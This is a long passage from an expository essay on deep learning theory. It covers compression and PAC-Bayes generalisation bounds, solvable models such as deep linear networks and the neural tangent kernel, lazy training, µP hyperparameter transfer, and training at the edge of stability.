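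It is less certain how far this carries over to networks. Wilson shows that a standard image network has a similar double-descent curve as its layers get wider, but the calculation above relies on linearity. The curve itself is also disputed. In 2023, Alicia Curth and colleagues, who did not address deep learning, argued that for several other methods the second descent disappears and the old U-shape returns if one measures the richness of the class properly.

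### Guarantees that grew with more data

If training tends to find solutions with small weights, a bound on the error on new data could depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. Theorists published many such bounds after 2016. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proposed five requirements for them. A bound should be small, vary with width and depth as the real error does, apply to the network that training actually produces, rise with the proportion of random labels, and fall with more data as fast as the real error does. They knew of no bound that met all of the first four requirements, and theorists had largely overlooked the fifth.

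They tested it on five-layer networks that classified handwritten digits. According to their fitted slopes, ten times as much data reduced the test error by about 63% but made two prominent bounds almost five times larger. The networks' weights moved further from their starting values when there was more data to fit, and this increased the bounds. The bounds did better with larger batches, but a good explanation shouldn't depend on the batch size.

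Nagarajan and Kolter then showed that in some cases no bound of this type could work. In one case, each example has a few values that reveal its class and a very large number of noise values. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one training step. On a new example, the revealing values contribute 4 to the score in the correct direction. If each example has 1,000 times as many noise values as there are training examples, the noise typically contributes about 1 in either direction, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example, the noise contributes another 32 in the correct direction, for a total of 36, because the classifier has memorised that example's noise.

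If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set but keep the labels and the revealing numbers the same, the noise contributes −32 and the total becomes −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The altered set was exactly as likely as the original to be drawn as training data. A classical guarantee rests on uniform convergence, which requires that on nearly every dataset that might be drawn, *every* function in the class has about the same error as on new data. The altered set violates this requirement by almost the largest possible amount. The problem remains even if the class contains only functions that training would produce and that have almost no test error.

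They found the same effect in a real two-layer network trained to tell apart points on two spheres of slightly different sizes. The network did well on new points, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, it misclassified all of the moved points.

The result is about a method of proof. It doesn't imply that generalisation has no explanation, and it doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation. There is still a good classical guarantee for the few weights that remain after deleting the linear classifier's noise weights, but that guarantee can't be extended to the original classifier.

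### Guarantees from compression

The most successful modern bounds take this route. They start from the same argument as the classical bound but don't treat all functions equally. Before seeing the data, someone fixes a file format that can describe every function in the class. Functions with short files then get a larger share of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. If the chosen function's file has $L$ bits, the bound becomes:

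$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound no longer depends on the size of the class. A network may be able to memorise anything, but the bound depends only on the file size of the function it actually learned. That file must be very small, however. With 50,000 examples, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.5 requires a file of at most about 4.5 kilobytes, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires one of at most about 180 bytes. The raw weights of the CIFAR-10 network above take up 6.6 megabytes.

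Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first useful numbers for networks with far more weights than examples. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which covers a random cloud of weight settings around the trained one. If a network still works when its weights are slightly off, we need fewer digits to describe it, so the bound is tighter. They trained networks on 55,000 handwritten digits to distinguish 0–4 from 5–9, then adjusted the cloud to get the best bound. The bounds hold with 96.5% probability:

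| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error of the trained network | Test error with random weight changes | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 135.2% |

Guessing would give 50% error, so the bounds for true labels prove that those networks learned something that applies to new data, while the bound for random labels correctly proves nothing. But the bounds for true labels are about five to seven times the error they limit. They are also a poor guide to choosing a network, because among the networks in the table trained on true labels, the one with the lowest bound has the highest test error.

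Harder images need much stronger compression. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) restricted training to a small random subset of the directions in which the weights could move, and rounded the result coarsely. Their bound on the error was 11.6% for handwritten digits in all ten classes, 58.2% for CIFAR-10 and 93.5% for ImageNet. Random guessing is wrong on 90% of CIFAR-10 images, while the best of Zhang and colleagues' uncompressed networks was wrong on 11 to 14% of the test images, depending on the regularisation.

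Wilson cites a much better figure from the same work, 16.6% for CIFAR-10. Lotfi and colleagues got it by first training a network on part of the data and then counting only the later changes. They warn that this explains very little, because nearly all the learning happens before the bound begins to apply.

Lotfi, Finzi and others extended the method to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They treated whole documents as the examples, because the words in a text are not independent. A language model's loss is infinite if it gives the correct next word zero probability, so they also mixed its predictions with a small amount of random guessing. Their bounds guarantee better performance than random guessing for networks with over 800 million weights, which shows that these networks don't merely repeat their training text.

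A file of weights tends to grow with the number of weights, whether or not they contain anything learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a file that records the training instead. A student network generates numbered batches of text, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A teacher network that is learning from real data selects one, the student trains on it, and the file records only the number of the selected batch. When student and teacher nearly agree, one of the first batches will do, so the number is short. Anyone with the file can rebuild the student without the teacher. Making such a file would take impossibly long, but the bound only requires that it exist, and its length is easy to calculate.

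Qiu and colleagues applied this to language models trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. The file was about one bit per weight, or 0.05 bits per token. The leading term of the guaranteed gap is then about 3.5% of the loss from random guessing, and a second term adds to it. Larger networks needed fewer bits per weight, so the guarantee improved with size, as real performance does. The guarantee still covers only the student, a close imitation of the network people would use.

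Other researchers are extending these bounds to language models after their initial training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) counts only the changes that reinforcement learning makes to an already trained network. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers language models that evaluate answers.

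### Is a preference for simplicity an explanation?

Wilson argues from compression bounds that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He thinks a method should be able to represent almost any function but be biased toward simple ones. He calls this a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard limit on what the method can represent.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial with terms up to $x^{150}$, trained with a penalty that grows with the power. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it is on $x$ and 1,024 when it is on $x^{10}$. When the data lie on a line, the polynomial fits a line, because that gives the smallest penalty. When the data are pure noise, it uses the higher powers and fits the noise. An ordinary polynomial therefore shows the same behavior that seemed strange in networks. Wilson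 also reports that Gaussian processes, a much older statistical method, reproduce the results for partly random labels on CIFAR-10. He makes a good case that neither harmless overfitting nor double descent is unique to deep learning.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorem depends on the size of a class, not on whether its members are simple. The guarantee is the same for ten very complicated functions, chosen in advance, as for ten straight lines. Whether a single function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, and for any given function, someone could design a file format in which its file is short. They know of no comparable theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual function to success on new data. Compression bounds resemble such a theorem, but they are tight only if functions that fit the data happen to have short files in the chosen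 format. In their view, this condition is an assumption about the data, and calling it "Occam's razor" makes it look like a principle.

The objection is correct about the explanation but doesn't weaken the guarantees. Once someone has fixed the format and measured the file, the bound holds even if the world isn't simple. But it doesn't explain why functions that fit photographs can be stored in short files when functions that fit random labels can't. Experiments by Lotfi and colleagues offer part of an answer. When they scrambled the pixels of every image, convolutional networks, which are designed to exploit the relations between neighbouring pixels, became much harder to compress and lost their advantage over plain networks. Simplicity in this sense therefore depends on how well the network matches the structure of the data, and a theory would need to account for both.

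Researchers also don't know exactly why networks prefer simple solutions. Lotfi and colleagues found evidence against one common explanation, the randomness of training on small batches. They obtained nearly the same CIFAR-10 bound for a standard network trained with small batches (74.7%) and with all the data at every step (75.3%). Wilson favours an explanation based on volume. In his account, simple solutions tend to lie in flat regions, where many weights can change without raising the loss, so they take up much more of the space of possible weights and are easier to find. He cites a supporting experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until some fit the data. The resulting networks did about as well on new examples as trained ones. He calls it an open question why larger networks should prefer simplicity more strongly.

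### How the bounds do on the six tests

Compression bounds do well on derivation and scope. The proof is complete, and the same argument covers polynomials, image classifiers and language models. But the bounds depend on the file size of the compressed model, which is measured. Nobody has derived it from the architecture, the data and the learning rule.

Generalization bounds have a clear but narrow range of validity, because they apply only when the new examples come from the same source as the training data. A bound for photographs of cows on grass therefore does not apply to photographs of cows on a beach.

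The bounds correctly predict the effects of some interventions but not others. They change as they should when pixels are scrambled or labels are randomised. But Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 bounds still favoured networks with fewer weights, although larger networks usually do better. Qiu and colleagues' results get the direction of this size effect right for language models.

The bounds are worst at predicting test error before it is measured. Calculating one requires training and compressing the network, and by then it is easier to measure the test error. Dziugaite and Roy had 10,000 spare images, enough to place the true error within about half a percentage point of the measured error. For kernel methods, a simpler relative of networks, theorists can predict test error accurately from a description of the data, but they cannot yet do this for networks in general.

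That also limits the bounds' practical use. The most promising case so far is Qiu and colleagues' experiment with a language model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss keeps falling, but the file grows faster, and the bound is best after about one pass through the data. An engineer could use such a calculation to decide when to stop training, but the usual method, measuring the loss on held-back text, takes much less computation.

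## Solvable models and the limit of very wide networks

Compression bounds are calculated after training, so they cannot predict what training will do. Other theorists start from the update rule and try to solve it. Nobody can do this for a language model, but theorists have made progress by studying simpler networks, much as Stommel explained the Gulf Stream's position by modeling the ocean as a rectangle. They have mostly studied networks without nonlinear functions and networks with infinitely wide layers.

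### Learning one pattern at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Several such multiplications are equivalent to a single one, so depth adds nothing to what the network can compute, though it does change how the network learns.

The smallest example has two weights. The network multiplies its input by $v$ and then by $w$, so its overall strength is $a = vw$, and the correct strength is $s$. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - vw)^2$ and the steps are very small, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

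$$\frac{dv}{dt} = w(s - vw), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = v(s - vw)$$

Each weight's rate of change depends on the size of the other, so when both are close to zero neither can grow quickly. The product rule gives $da/dt = (v^2 + w^2)(s - a)$. Weights that start equal stay equal, in which case $v^2$ and $w^2$ are both $a$, and:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)e^{-2st}}$$

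Biologists use the same equation for a population that grows until it reaches a limit. From a small starting value $a_0$, the strength hardly changes at first, then rises steeply and levels off at $s$. It reaches $s/2$ at time $\frac{1}{2s}\ln(s/a_0 - 1)$.

A larger linear network has many inputs and outputs, and the correlations between them can be split into separate patterns, each with its own strength $s$. Saxe and colleagues showed that, under some conditions, the network learns each pattern independently, as a two-weight network would. If a network learns the properties of living things from their names, for example, the difference between plants and animals would typically be a strong pattern, because it affects many species and properties, while the difference between two kinds of bird would be a weak one.

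If every pattern starts at 0.001, one with a strength of 3 is half learned at time 1.33 and one with a strength of 1 at time 3.45. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached about 1.4% of its final value. This staggering comes from depth, because a network with a single layer would follow $da/dt = s - a$ and half learn both patterns at time 0.69.

Real networks often behave this way, with long plateaus in the loss followed by sudden improvement. *Neural networks*, a survey from 2023, credits later work by Saxe and others with showing that deep linear networks qualitatively reproduce several features of how infants acquire concepts, including learning broad categories before narrow ones.

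The theory may also explain networks' bias towards simple solutions, which compression bounds only measure. If the noise in a dataset consists mostly of weak patterns, a network learns the real patterns first. Simon and colleagues describe the benefit for generalisation as a hypothesis, but report that theorists have shown that greater depth and smaller starting weights, among other things, strengthen the bias towards strong patterns.

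Deep linear networks also can't get stuck in a poor solution. Apart from the best solutions, every point where the gradient is zero has some direction in which a small change lowers the loss. In the two-weight network, the only such point is where both weights are zero. Training slows down near it, which produces the plateau.

Saxe and colleagues used the theory to predict that, with suitable starting weights, even a very deep network should need only a limited number of extra training steps, and that the best learning rate should fall in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Both predictions held when they trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on handwritten digits. With the usual random starting weights, training took longer as depth increased. Starting instead with random orthogonal matrices, which don't change the length of the vectors they multiply, removed this slowdown.

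The exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the starting weights keep the patterns from interfering with one another, and that the training steps are tiny, which excludes the oscillations of real training at the "edge of stability". Its most important limitation is that it covers only linear networks, which would do badly on most of the tasks for which people use deep learning.

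Even when some of these assumptions didn't hold, Saxe and colleagues' formula roughly matched linear networks that started from small random weights and a nonlinear network that learned the properties of 32 artificial items. But they warned that the second match probably depended on the task. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach by building a theory of some nonlinear networks out of linear modules.

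### Why very wide networks are simple

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, kept the nonlinear functions and let the number of units in each hidden layer grow to infinity. Large numbers make networks simpler for much the same reason that they make gases simpler.

Suppose a network adds up the contributions of $m$ hidden units. The units start with random weights, so their contributions partly cancel, and the sum is typically about $\sqrt{m}$. The usual scaling divides this sum by $\sqrt{m}$ to keep the output at a reasonable size. But training can change all the contributions in the same direction, so the changes add up. If each contribution changes by $\delta$, the output changes by $m\delta/\sqrt{m} = \sqrt{m}\,\delta$. Changing the output by 1 therefore requires each contribution to change by only $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units and 0.001 for a million.

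Over such a short distance, any smooth curve is almost a straight line. The curvature of each unit's response adds an error of about $\delta^2$, and together these errors change the output by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which shrinks to zero as the network gets wider. The output is then a linear function of the weights, though still a nonlinear function of the input.

The neural tangent kernel describes what training does to such a network:

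$$K(x, x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$, and the sum runs over all its weights. $K$ measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$. Lyu and colleagues used the condition number of a matrix of the values of $K$ to explain why gated layers train faster.

In an ordinary network, $K$ depends on the random starting weights and changes as they change. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width it depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the scale of the starting weights, and that it stays constant during training. If $\mathbf{f}$ lists the outputs for all the training examples and $\mathbf{y}$ the correct answers, then for squared error, in suitable units of time:

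$$\frac{d\mathbf{f}}{dt} = -K(\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{y})$$

Because $K$ is constant, this equation is easy to solve. The error splits into independent components, each of which shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of $K$. A component with an eigenvalue of 3 halves every 0.23 units of time, and one with an eigenvalue of 1 halves every 0.69 units.

If all the eigenvalues are positive, the training loss goes to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that this condition holds when the inputs all have the same length and the nonlinear function is not a polynomial. This explains why gradient descent doesn't get stuck in these networks. In Jacot and colleagues' experiments, which included handwritten digits, wide but finite networks behaved much like the infinite ones.

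### Predicting test error from the data

A network with a constant kernel reaches the same solution as kernel regression, an older statistical method that theorists understand well. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple derivation of a formula for kernel regression's average error on new data.

The kernel determines a set of basic functions, from which any target function can be assembled. Each basic function has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, which is larger if the network learns that function more easily. The target contains an amount $v_i$ of it. With $n$ training examples, the calculation first finds the number $c$ that satisfies:

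$$n = \sum_i L_i, \qquad L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + c}$$

$L_i$ is the learnability of each function, from 0 for not learned at all to 1 for fully learned. For data without noise, the average squared test error is then:

$$E = \frac{n}{n - \sum_i L_i^2}\,\sum_i (1 - L_i)^2\, v_i^2$$

The learnabilities always add up to the number of examples, so if some functions have higher learnability, others must have lower. Suppose there are 10 functions with an eigenvalue of 1 and 1,000 with an eigenvalue of 0.001, and the network has 100 examples. Then $c$ is about 0.0101, and the learnability is 0.99 for each of the strong functions and 0.09 for each of the weak ones. If the target is one of the strong functions, the test error is about 0.0001, compared with 1 for always answering zero. If the target is one of the weak functions, the error is 1.01, which is slightly worse than always answering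 zero.

A kernel that makes some functions easier to learn must make others harder. This is a more informative version of the no-free-lunch theorem because it quantifies the tradeoff. One function that becomes harder to learn is parity, which indicates whether an odd number of the inputs are "on". With 31 inputs, a fully connected network in this limit would need at least 537 million examples to reduce its error to 0.25.

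The formula requires no trained network. Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared its predictions with networks that had four hidden layers of 500 units. They found good agreement throughout, both on artificial tasks and on pairs of classes from two image collections, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In one experiment, the agreement was still good with layers only 20 units wide.

They also used the theory to explain an odd observation from 2020. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, a network does about equally well with a small or a large training set, as long as it hasn't yet fitted the small one. According to the theory, the number of steps limits what the network can learn early in training, and the amount of data limits it only later.

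The derivation isn't a proof, because it replaces the network's actual features with random numbers that have the same averages and correlations. The formula also requires knowing the target function, and for the images Simon, Dickens and colleagues had to estimate the eigenvalues from a large sample. They didn't test the formula on large networks, though they cite other work in which similar equations matched kernel regression on a harder image collection.

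### Lazy training

The calculation works because the weights barely move during training. For the same reason, each hidden unit ends up responding to an input almost exactly as it did at random initialisation, so no unit learns to detect edges or faces. Jacot and colleagues pointed out that the tiny changes in the earlier layers add up and help to fit the data. But the network still doesn't learn features, and most researchers think that learning features is a large part of why deep learning works.

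Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behaviour lazy training and showed that scale causes it, not width as such. Even the two-weight linear network can be lazy. Suppose the target $s$ is 3 and the weights start at $v = 10$ and $w = 0$. Then $w$ only has to rise to 0.3, $v$ changes by less than 0.1%, and the strength follows the linear equation $da/dt \approx 100(s - a)$. If both weights instead start at 0.032, each has to grow about 55-fold, and the strength follows the S-shaped curve above.

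Chizat and colleagues derived a number that shows in advance when training will be lazy. For squared error, it is the network's initial distance from the target, multiplied by the curvature of its output as a function of the weights and divided by the square of the slope. In the two-weight network this is:

$$R = \frac{|s - vw|}{v^2 + w^2}$$

$R$ is 0.03 for the first pair of starting weights and about 1,500 for the second. Training is lazy if $R$ is much less than 1, but it may also be lazy when $R$ is large. Oceanographers use the Rossby number in a similar way, to predict when the simple balance of forces will hold.

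Wide networks can avoid laziness if the output is divided by $m$ instead of $\sqrt{m}$. When all $m$ contributions change by $\delta$, the output then changes by just $\delta$, so each unit has to change substantially however wide the network is:

| | Lazy training | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of hidden units divided by | $\sqrt{m}$ | $m$ |
| Change in each unit needed to move the output by 1, with 10,000 units | 0.01 | 1 |
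| Initial output of a very wide network | Random, about 1 | Close to 0 |
| Features | Stay as they started | Adapt to the data |
| Equation for training | Linear and solvable | Nonlinear, solved only in special cases |

Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to a material under stress. A small force stretches the material but keeps its internal structure, while a larger force rearranges that structure.

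Chizat and colleagues tested both scalings on an artificial task in which a small network with three hidden units supplied the correct answers. With the lazy scaling, wider networks did worse on new data. With the other scaling, the error on new data stayed close to zero. Plots of a two-dimensional version show the hidden units turning towards the directions of the small network's three units.

They also made standard image networks lazy by multiplying their outputs by ten million. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.0% to 56.7% for a wide ResNet and from 89.7% to 61.7% for a wide VGG-11. Some older methods with fixed features get more than 80%.

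Feature learning probably matters less than these figures suggest. The lazy networks got only 55% and 61% of the *training* images right, although in theory a wide enough network can fit them all. Some eigenvalues were so small that the corresponding errors would have taken far too long to disappear. Chizat and colleagues cite a lazy network with a more suitable design that reached 77.4%. That is still well short of the ordinary networks, so lazy training is unlikely to explain their success.

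It may describe some later stages of training better. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, in which engineers briefly train a finished language model on a new task, is close to lazy. The network has already learned useful features by then and may need only small adjustments.

### Tuning a small network instead of a large one

The distinction between lazy training and feature learning led to the most practical result in this part of the theory. Engineers had long known that the best learning rate for a small network may be wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues explained why and proposed a fix.

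*Tensor Programs V* (2022) illustrates the problem with a linear network that has one input, one output and $n$ hidden units. As is standard, each unit starts with an incoming weight of about 1 and an outgoing weight of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. One training step with a learning rate of 1 changes each unit's outgoing weight by $\theta$ times its incoming weight, and its incoming weight by $\theta$ times its outgoing weight, where $\theta$ depends on the error. The changes to the outgoing weights alter the output by about $\theta n$, but the changes to the incoming weights alter it by only about $\theta$. With 1,000 units, the first effect is about 1,000 times as large as the second.

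A wider network therefore needs a lower learning rate to keep its output from exploding. But no single rate is right for both layers, because a rate low enough for the outgoing layer leaves the incoming layer almost untrained. Dividing the rate for all layers by the width leads to the lazy limit.

Maximal update parameterization, or µP, gives each layer its own scaling. In the example, it starts the outgoing weights at about $1/n$, divides their learning rate by $n$, and multiplies the learning rate of the incoming weights by $n$. Each layer then changes the output by about $\theta$ at any width. The rules are different for Adam. When the width doubles, engineers halve the learning rates of the hidden and output layers, keep the input layer's the same, and halve the initial size of the output weights.

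An earlier paper by Yang and Hu derived the rules for ordinary gradient descent by asking which scalings give sensible training at infinite width, and *Tensor Programs V* extended them to Adam. According to Simon and colleagues, every scaling that lets the network train without blowing up leads to either lazy training or feature learning, and µP is the one under which all layers learn features.

With standard scaling, the best learning rate for a simple image classifier changed about tenfold as its width increased from 256 to 8,192. With µP it stayed nearly constant, and the same was true of transformers. Engineers can therefore look for good settings on a small, cheap network and copy them to a large one. Yang and colleagues tried this on several language models:

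| Large network | Network used for tuning | Loss with existing settings | Loss with copied settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 110 million weights | 13 million weights | 1.995 | 1.970 |
| BERT-large, 350 million weights | 13 million weights | 1.731 | 1.683 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion weights | 40 million weights | 2.03 | 1.98 |

For GPT-3, the search used 7% as much computation as training the large network once. The resulting network was better than the original on most of the tests and comparable to a version of GPT-3 with twice as many weights. When Yang and colleagues copied settings to the BERT networks without µP, training diverged.

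Either of two differences besides µP could account for some of the improvement in the GPT-3 comparison. The network trained with the original settings used a different method of encoding the positions of words, by mistake. The µP network was trained with more precise arithmetic because it kept diverging otherwise.

A smaller experiment on translation is a fairer test because Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same computing budget. They repeated each search 25 times. Tuning a network a quarter as wide and copying its settings to the full network gave a median score of 35.33 on a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 35.00 for tuning the full network directly. Copying the settings was also more reliable, with a 25th-percentile score of 35.27, compared with 33.62 for direct tuning.

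Settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, don't transfer this way, because the right amount also depends on the size of the dataset. Yang and colleagues also found that the small network should be at least about 256 units wide. The method is useful only if the best settings stop changing at a width where the loss is still improving, since otherwise there would be no point in training the larger network. The theory doesn't guarantee that such a width exists, and Yang and colleagues couldn't explain why it does in practice. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that a few statistics of the network stabilize quickly as it gets wider and largely determine the best settings.

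### Depth and mixtures of experts

In 2022, only experiments showed that settings transfer between networks of different *depths*, and only for one of the two common transformer designs. Theorists have since treated depth much as they treat width. In most modern networks, each layer adds its output to a running total. If 100 layers add unrelated contributions of size 1, the total is about 10, but if the contributions all point the same way, it is 100. One can therefore divide each contribution by the square root of the depth or by the depth itself.

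As the number of layers grows, dividing each layer's contribution by the depth makes the running total change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing by the square root of the depth makes it wander randomly. According to Simon and colleagues, Dey and colleagues found in 2025 that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under the two rules. It isn't yet clear which limit is more important.

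Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. Such a layer can grow in the number of experts, their size or the share used for each word. Theorists began to analyse these options in 2025 and 2026, but Simon and colleagues say researchers still need to clarify how the different limits interact.

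### Could engineers have found the rules without the theory?

*Quick paper review* accepts that µP is a notable exception to deep learning theory's lack of practical results, but gives it little credit, arguing that engineers could find such rules by experiment or derive them from simple toy models. It also reports, based on conversations with engineers, that academic theories of this kind haven't been useful for large language models.

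The point about toy models is true, as the two-layer example above shows, but a calculation on a toy model is still theory. Stommel's rectangular ocean was also a toy model, and nobody considers it a worse theory for being simple. The objection does suggest that the elaborate mathematics of infinite networks wasn't needed to find the rules, though that mathematics may still be needed to show that the rules work for many architectures and that no other scaling would work.

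Experiments alone could also have produced a rule for adjusting one learning rate as networks get wider, but wide networks with standard scaling did worse than µP networks even at their best learning rate. To do as well, an experimenter would have had to vary the learning rates and starting weights of several layers at once, without knowing that these were the problem. Yang and colleagues describe researchers before 2022 as having conflicting assumptions, with some tuning each size of network separately and others using the same settings for all sizes.

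It is harder to say how much frontier developers use the theory. Conversations with an unknown number of engineers are weak evidence, especially about companies that don't publish their methods. OpenAI, at least, has known about µP from the start, since its employees helped write *Tensor Programs V*. One of them, Jakub Pachocki, became the company's chief scientist in 2024. But that doesn't establish that OpenAI trains its current models with µP, or that the method saves it much.

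### Are real networks approximations of infinite ones?

Applying these results to real networks requires an assumption that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. They suggest that a finite network approximates an infinite one as a grid approximates a continuous fluid. Climate modellers use coarse grids to save computation, not because coarse grids are better. If the hypothesis is right, limiting a network's width and depth also saves computation without making the network better, and the same may be true of other settings, such as the size of the training steps.

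The hypothesis implies that, with the right scaling, a larger network should do at least as well as a smaller one. Yang and colleagues tested this on four-layer transformers, increasing the width from 256 to 32,768 without changing the other settings. The wider networks matched or beat the narrower ones throughout training, except briefly near the start. The team trained each network only once, so the exception may be noise. With standard scaling, wider networks sometimes did worse, but according to the theory, the scaling caused this.

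Simon and colleagues say that the hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that couldn't be obtained otherwise. This condition is hard to meet because if narrow networks generalised better, for example, a defender could reply that an infinite network with a suitable penalty on its weights would do equally well. The hypothesis will be hard to refute until someone states it more precisely, which Simon and colleagues admit nobody has done.

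There is also more than one infinite-width limit. A real network's width is usually much smaller than its number of training examples, so letting the width grow while the amount of data stays fixed can be misleading. In the linear regression described earlier, noise added 11.1 to the test error with 110 weights and 100 examples. It adds 10.1 with 1,100 weights and 1,000 examples, but only 0.1 with 1,100 weights and the original 100 examples. The added error depends mainly on the ratio of weights to examples. Theorists therefore also study limits in which width and data grow together, and these limits are probably needed to explain how loss depends on scale.

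### The three theories on the six tests

| Test | Deep linear networks | Neural tangent kernel | µP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation from a stated description | Passes, for idealised data and starting weights | Passes for training. The formula for test error rests on an unproved assumption. | Passes for width. The original evidence for depth was experimental. |
| Prediction before measurement | Partly passes. Plateaus were familiar, but the theory also predicted how the best learning rate changes with depth. | Passes for small networks, whose test error it predicts from the data | Passes. It gives a good learning rate for a large network before anyone trains it, but only after experiments on a small one. |
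| Correct answers about interventions | Passes for depth and starting weights in linear networks | Passes for the amount of data and the scale of the output | Passes for width |
| A stated range of validity | Partly passes. It should fail once nonlinear effects matter, but no number shows when. | Passes, because $R$ can be calculated before training | Partly passes. The minimum width comes from experiments. |
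| Scope across systems | Weak beyond linear networks | Covers many architectures, but only when training is lazy | Works for image classifiers, translation and language models |
| Use in place of trial and error | Suggests better starting weights | Little so far | Passes for several important settings, though some search remains |

The strongest results are narrow in scope. µP determines how the best hyperparameters change with width, but not what they are, how low the loss will be or what the network will learn. The tangent kernel gives the loss, but only for networks whose features don't change during training.

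A theory of real networks would have to handle nonlinearity in both the weights and the inputs. Deep linear networks are nonlinear only in their weights, and networks with a constant tangent kernel are nonlinear only in their inputs. Theorists have solved some cases with both kinds of nonlinearity, such as two-layer networks whose units square their input. They have also proved that, when the target depends on only a few directions in the data, networks that learn features can need fewer examples than any kernel method. But each of these results relies on its own assumptions about the data, and Simon and colleagues put a more general solvable model first on their list of open problems.

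## Empirical laws of training and scale

Theorists who study solvable models start from the update rule and work towards real networks. They can also start by measuring real networks, find a simple regularity and then look for its cause. Physicists have often worked this way. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published the rule that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last $5.2^{1.5}$, or 11.9, Earth years, and it does. Kepler couldn't explain the exponent, which Newton derived from his law of gravity in 1687. Robert Boyle found in 1662 that halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure, and physicists later explained that the pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls of the container. Their explanation also showed that Boyle's law fails in gases so dense that the size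 of the molecules and the forces between them matter.

Simon and colleagues see such laws as precedents for what is happening in deep learning. Theorists can now largely explain how the curvature of the loss changes during training. They have no agreed explanation of how the loss falls as networks and datasets grow, although companies rely on that regularity to plan large training runs.

### Training at the edge of stability

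The curvature of the loss is how fast its gradient changes as the weights change. Near the bottom of a bowl with curvature $S$, the loss is about $\tfrac{1}{2}Sx^2$ above its minimum, where $x$ is the distance from the bottom. The gradient is $Sx$, so one step of gradient descent gives:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta S x_t = (1 - \eta S)\,x_t$$

The distance shrinks only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so $S$ must be below $2/\eta$. The loss of the one-weight network, $(2w-10)^2$, has a curvature of 8, so that network trained only at learning rates below 0.25. At a learning rate of 0.02, the limit on the curvature is 100. With a curvature of 90, each step multiplies the distance by −0.8, so the weight crosses the bottom at every step but gets closer to it. With a curvature of 110, the factor is −1.2, and after 25 steps the weight is 95 times as far from the bottom as it started.

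The loss of a network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction. Sharpness is the largest curvature, or formally the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If a bowl has a curvature of 20 in one direction and 1 in another, a learning rate of 0.09 works, but at 0.11 the weights diverge along the steep direction. Textbooks therefore advise keeping the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness, which guarantees that the loss falls at every step.

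Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that neural networks train successfully without meeting this condition. They used full-batch gradient descent, which involves no randomness because it computes the gradient from all the training examples at every step. In a small image classifier with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached the limit of 200. The weights then swung back and forth along the steepest direction, a little further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. The loss then came down and kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, although by the textbook calculation training should have diverged. The sharpness meanwhile stayed at or just above 200.

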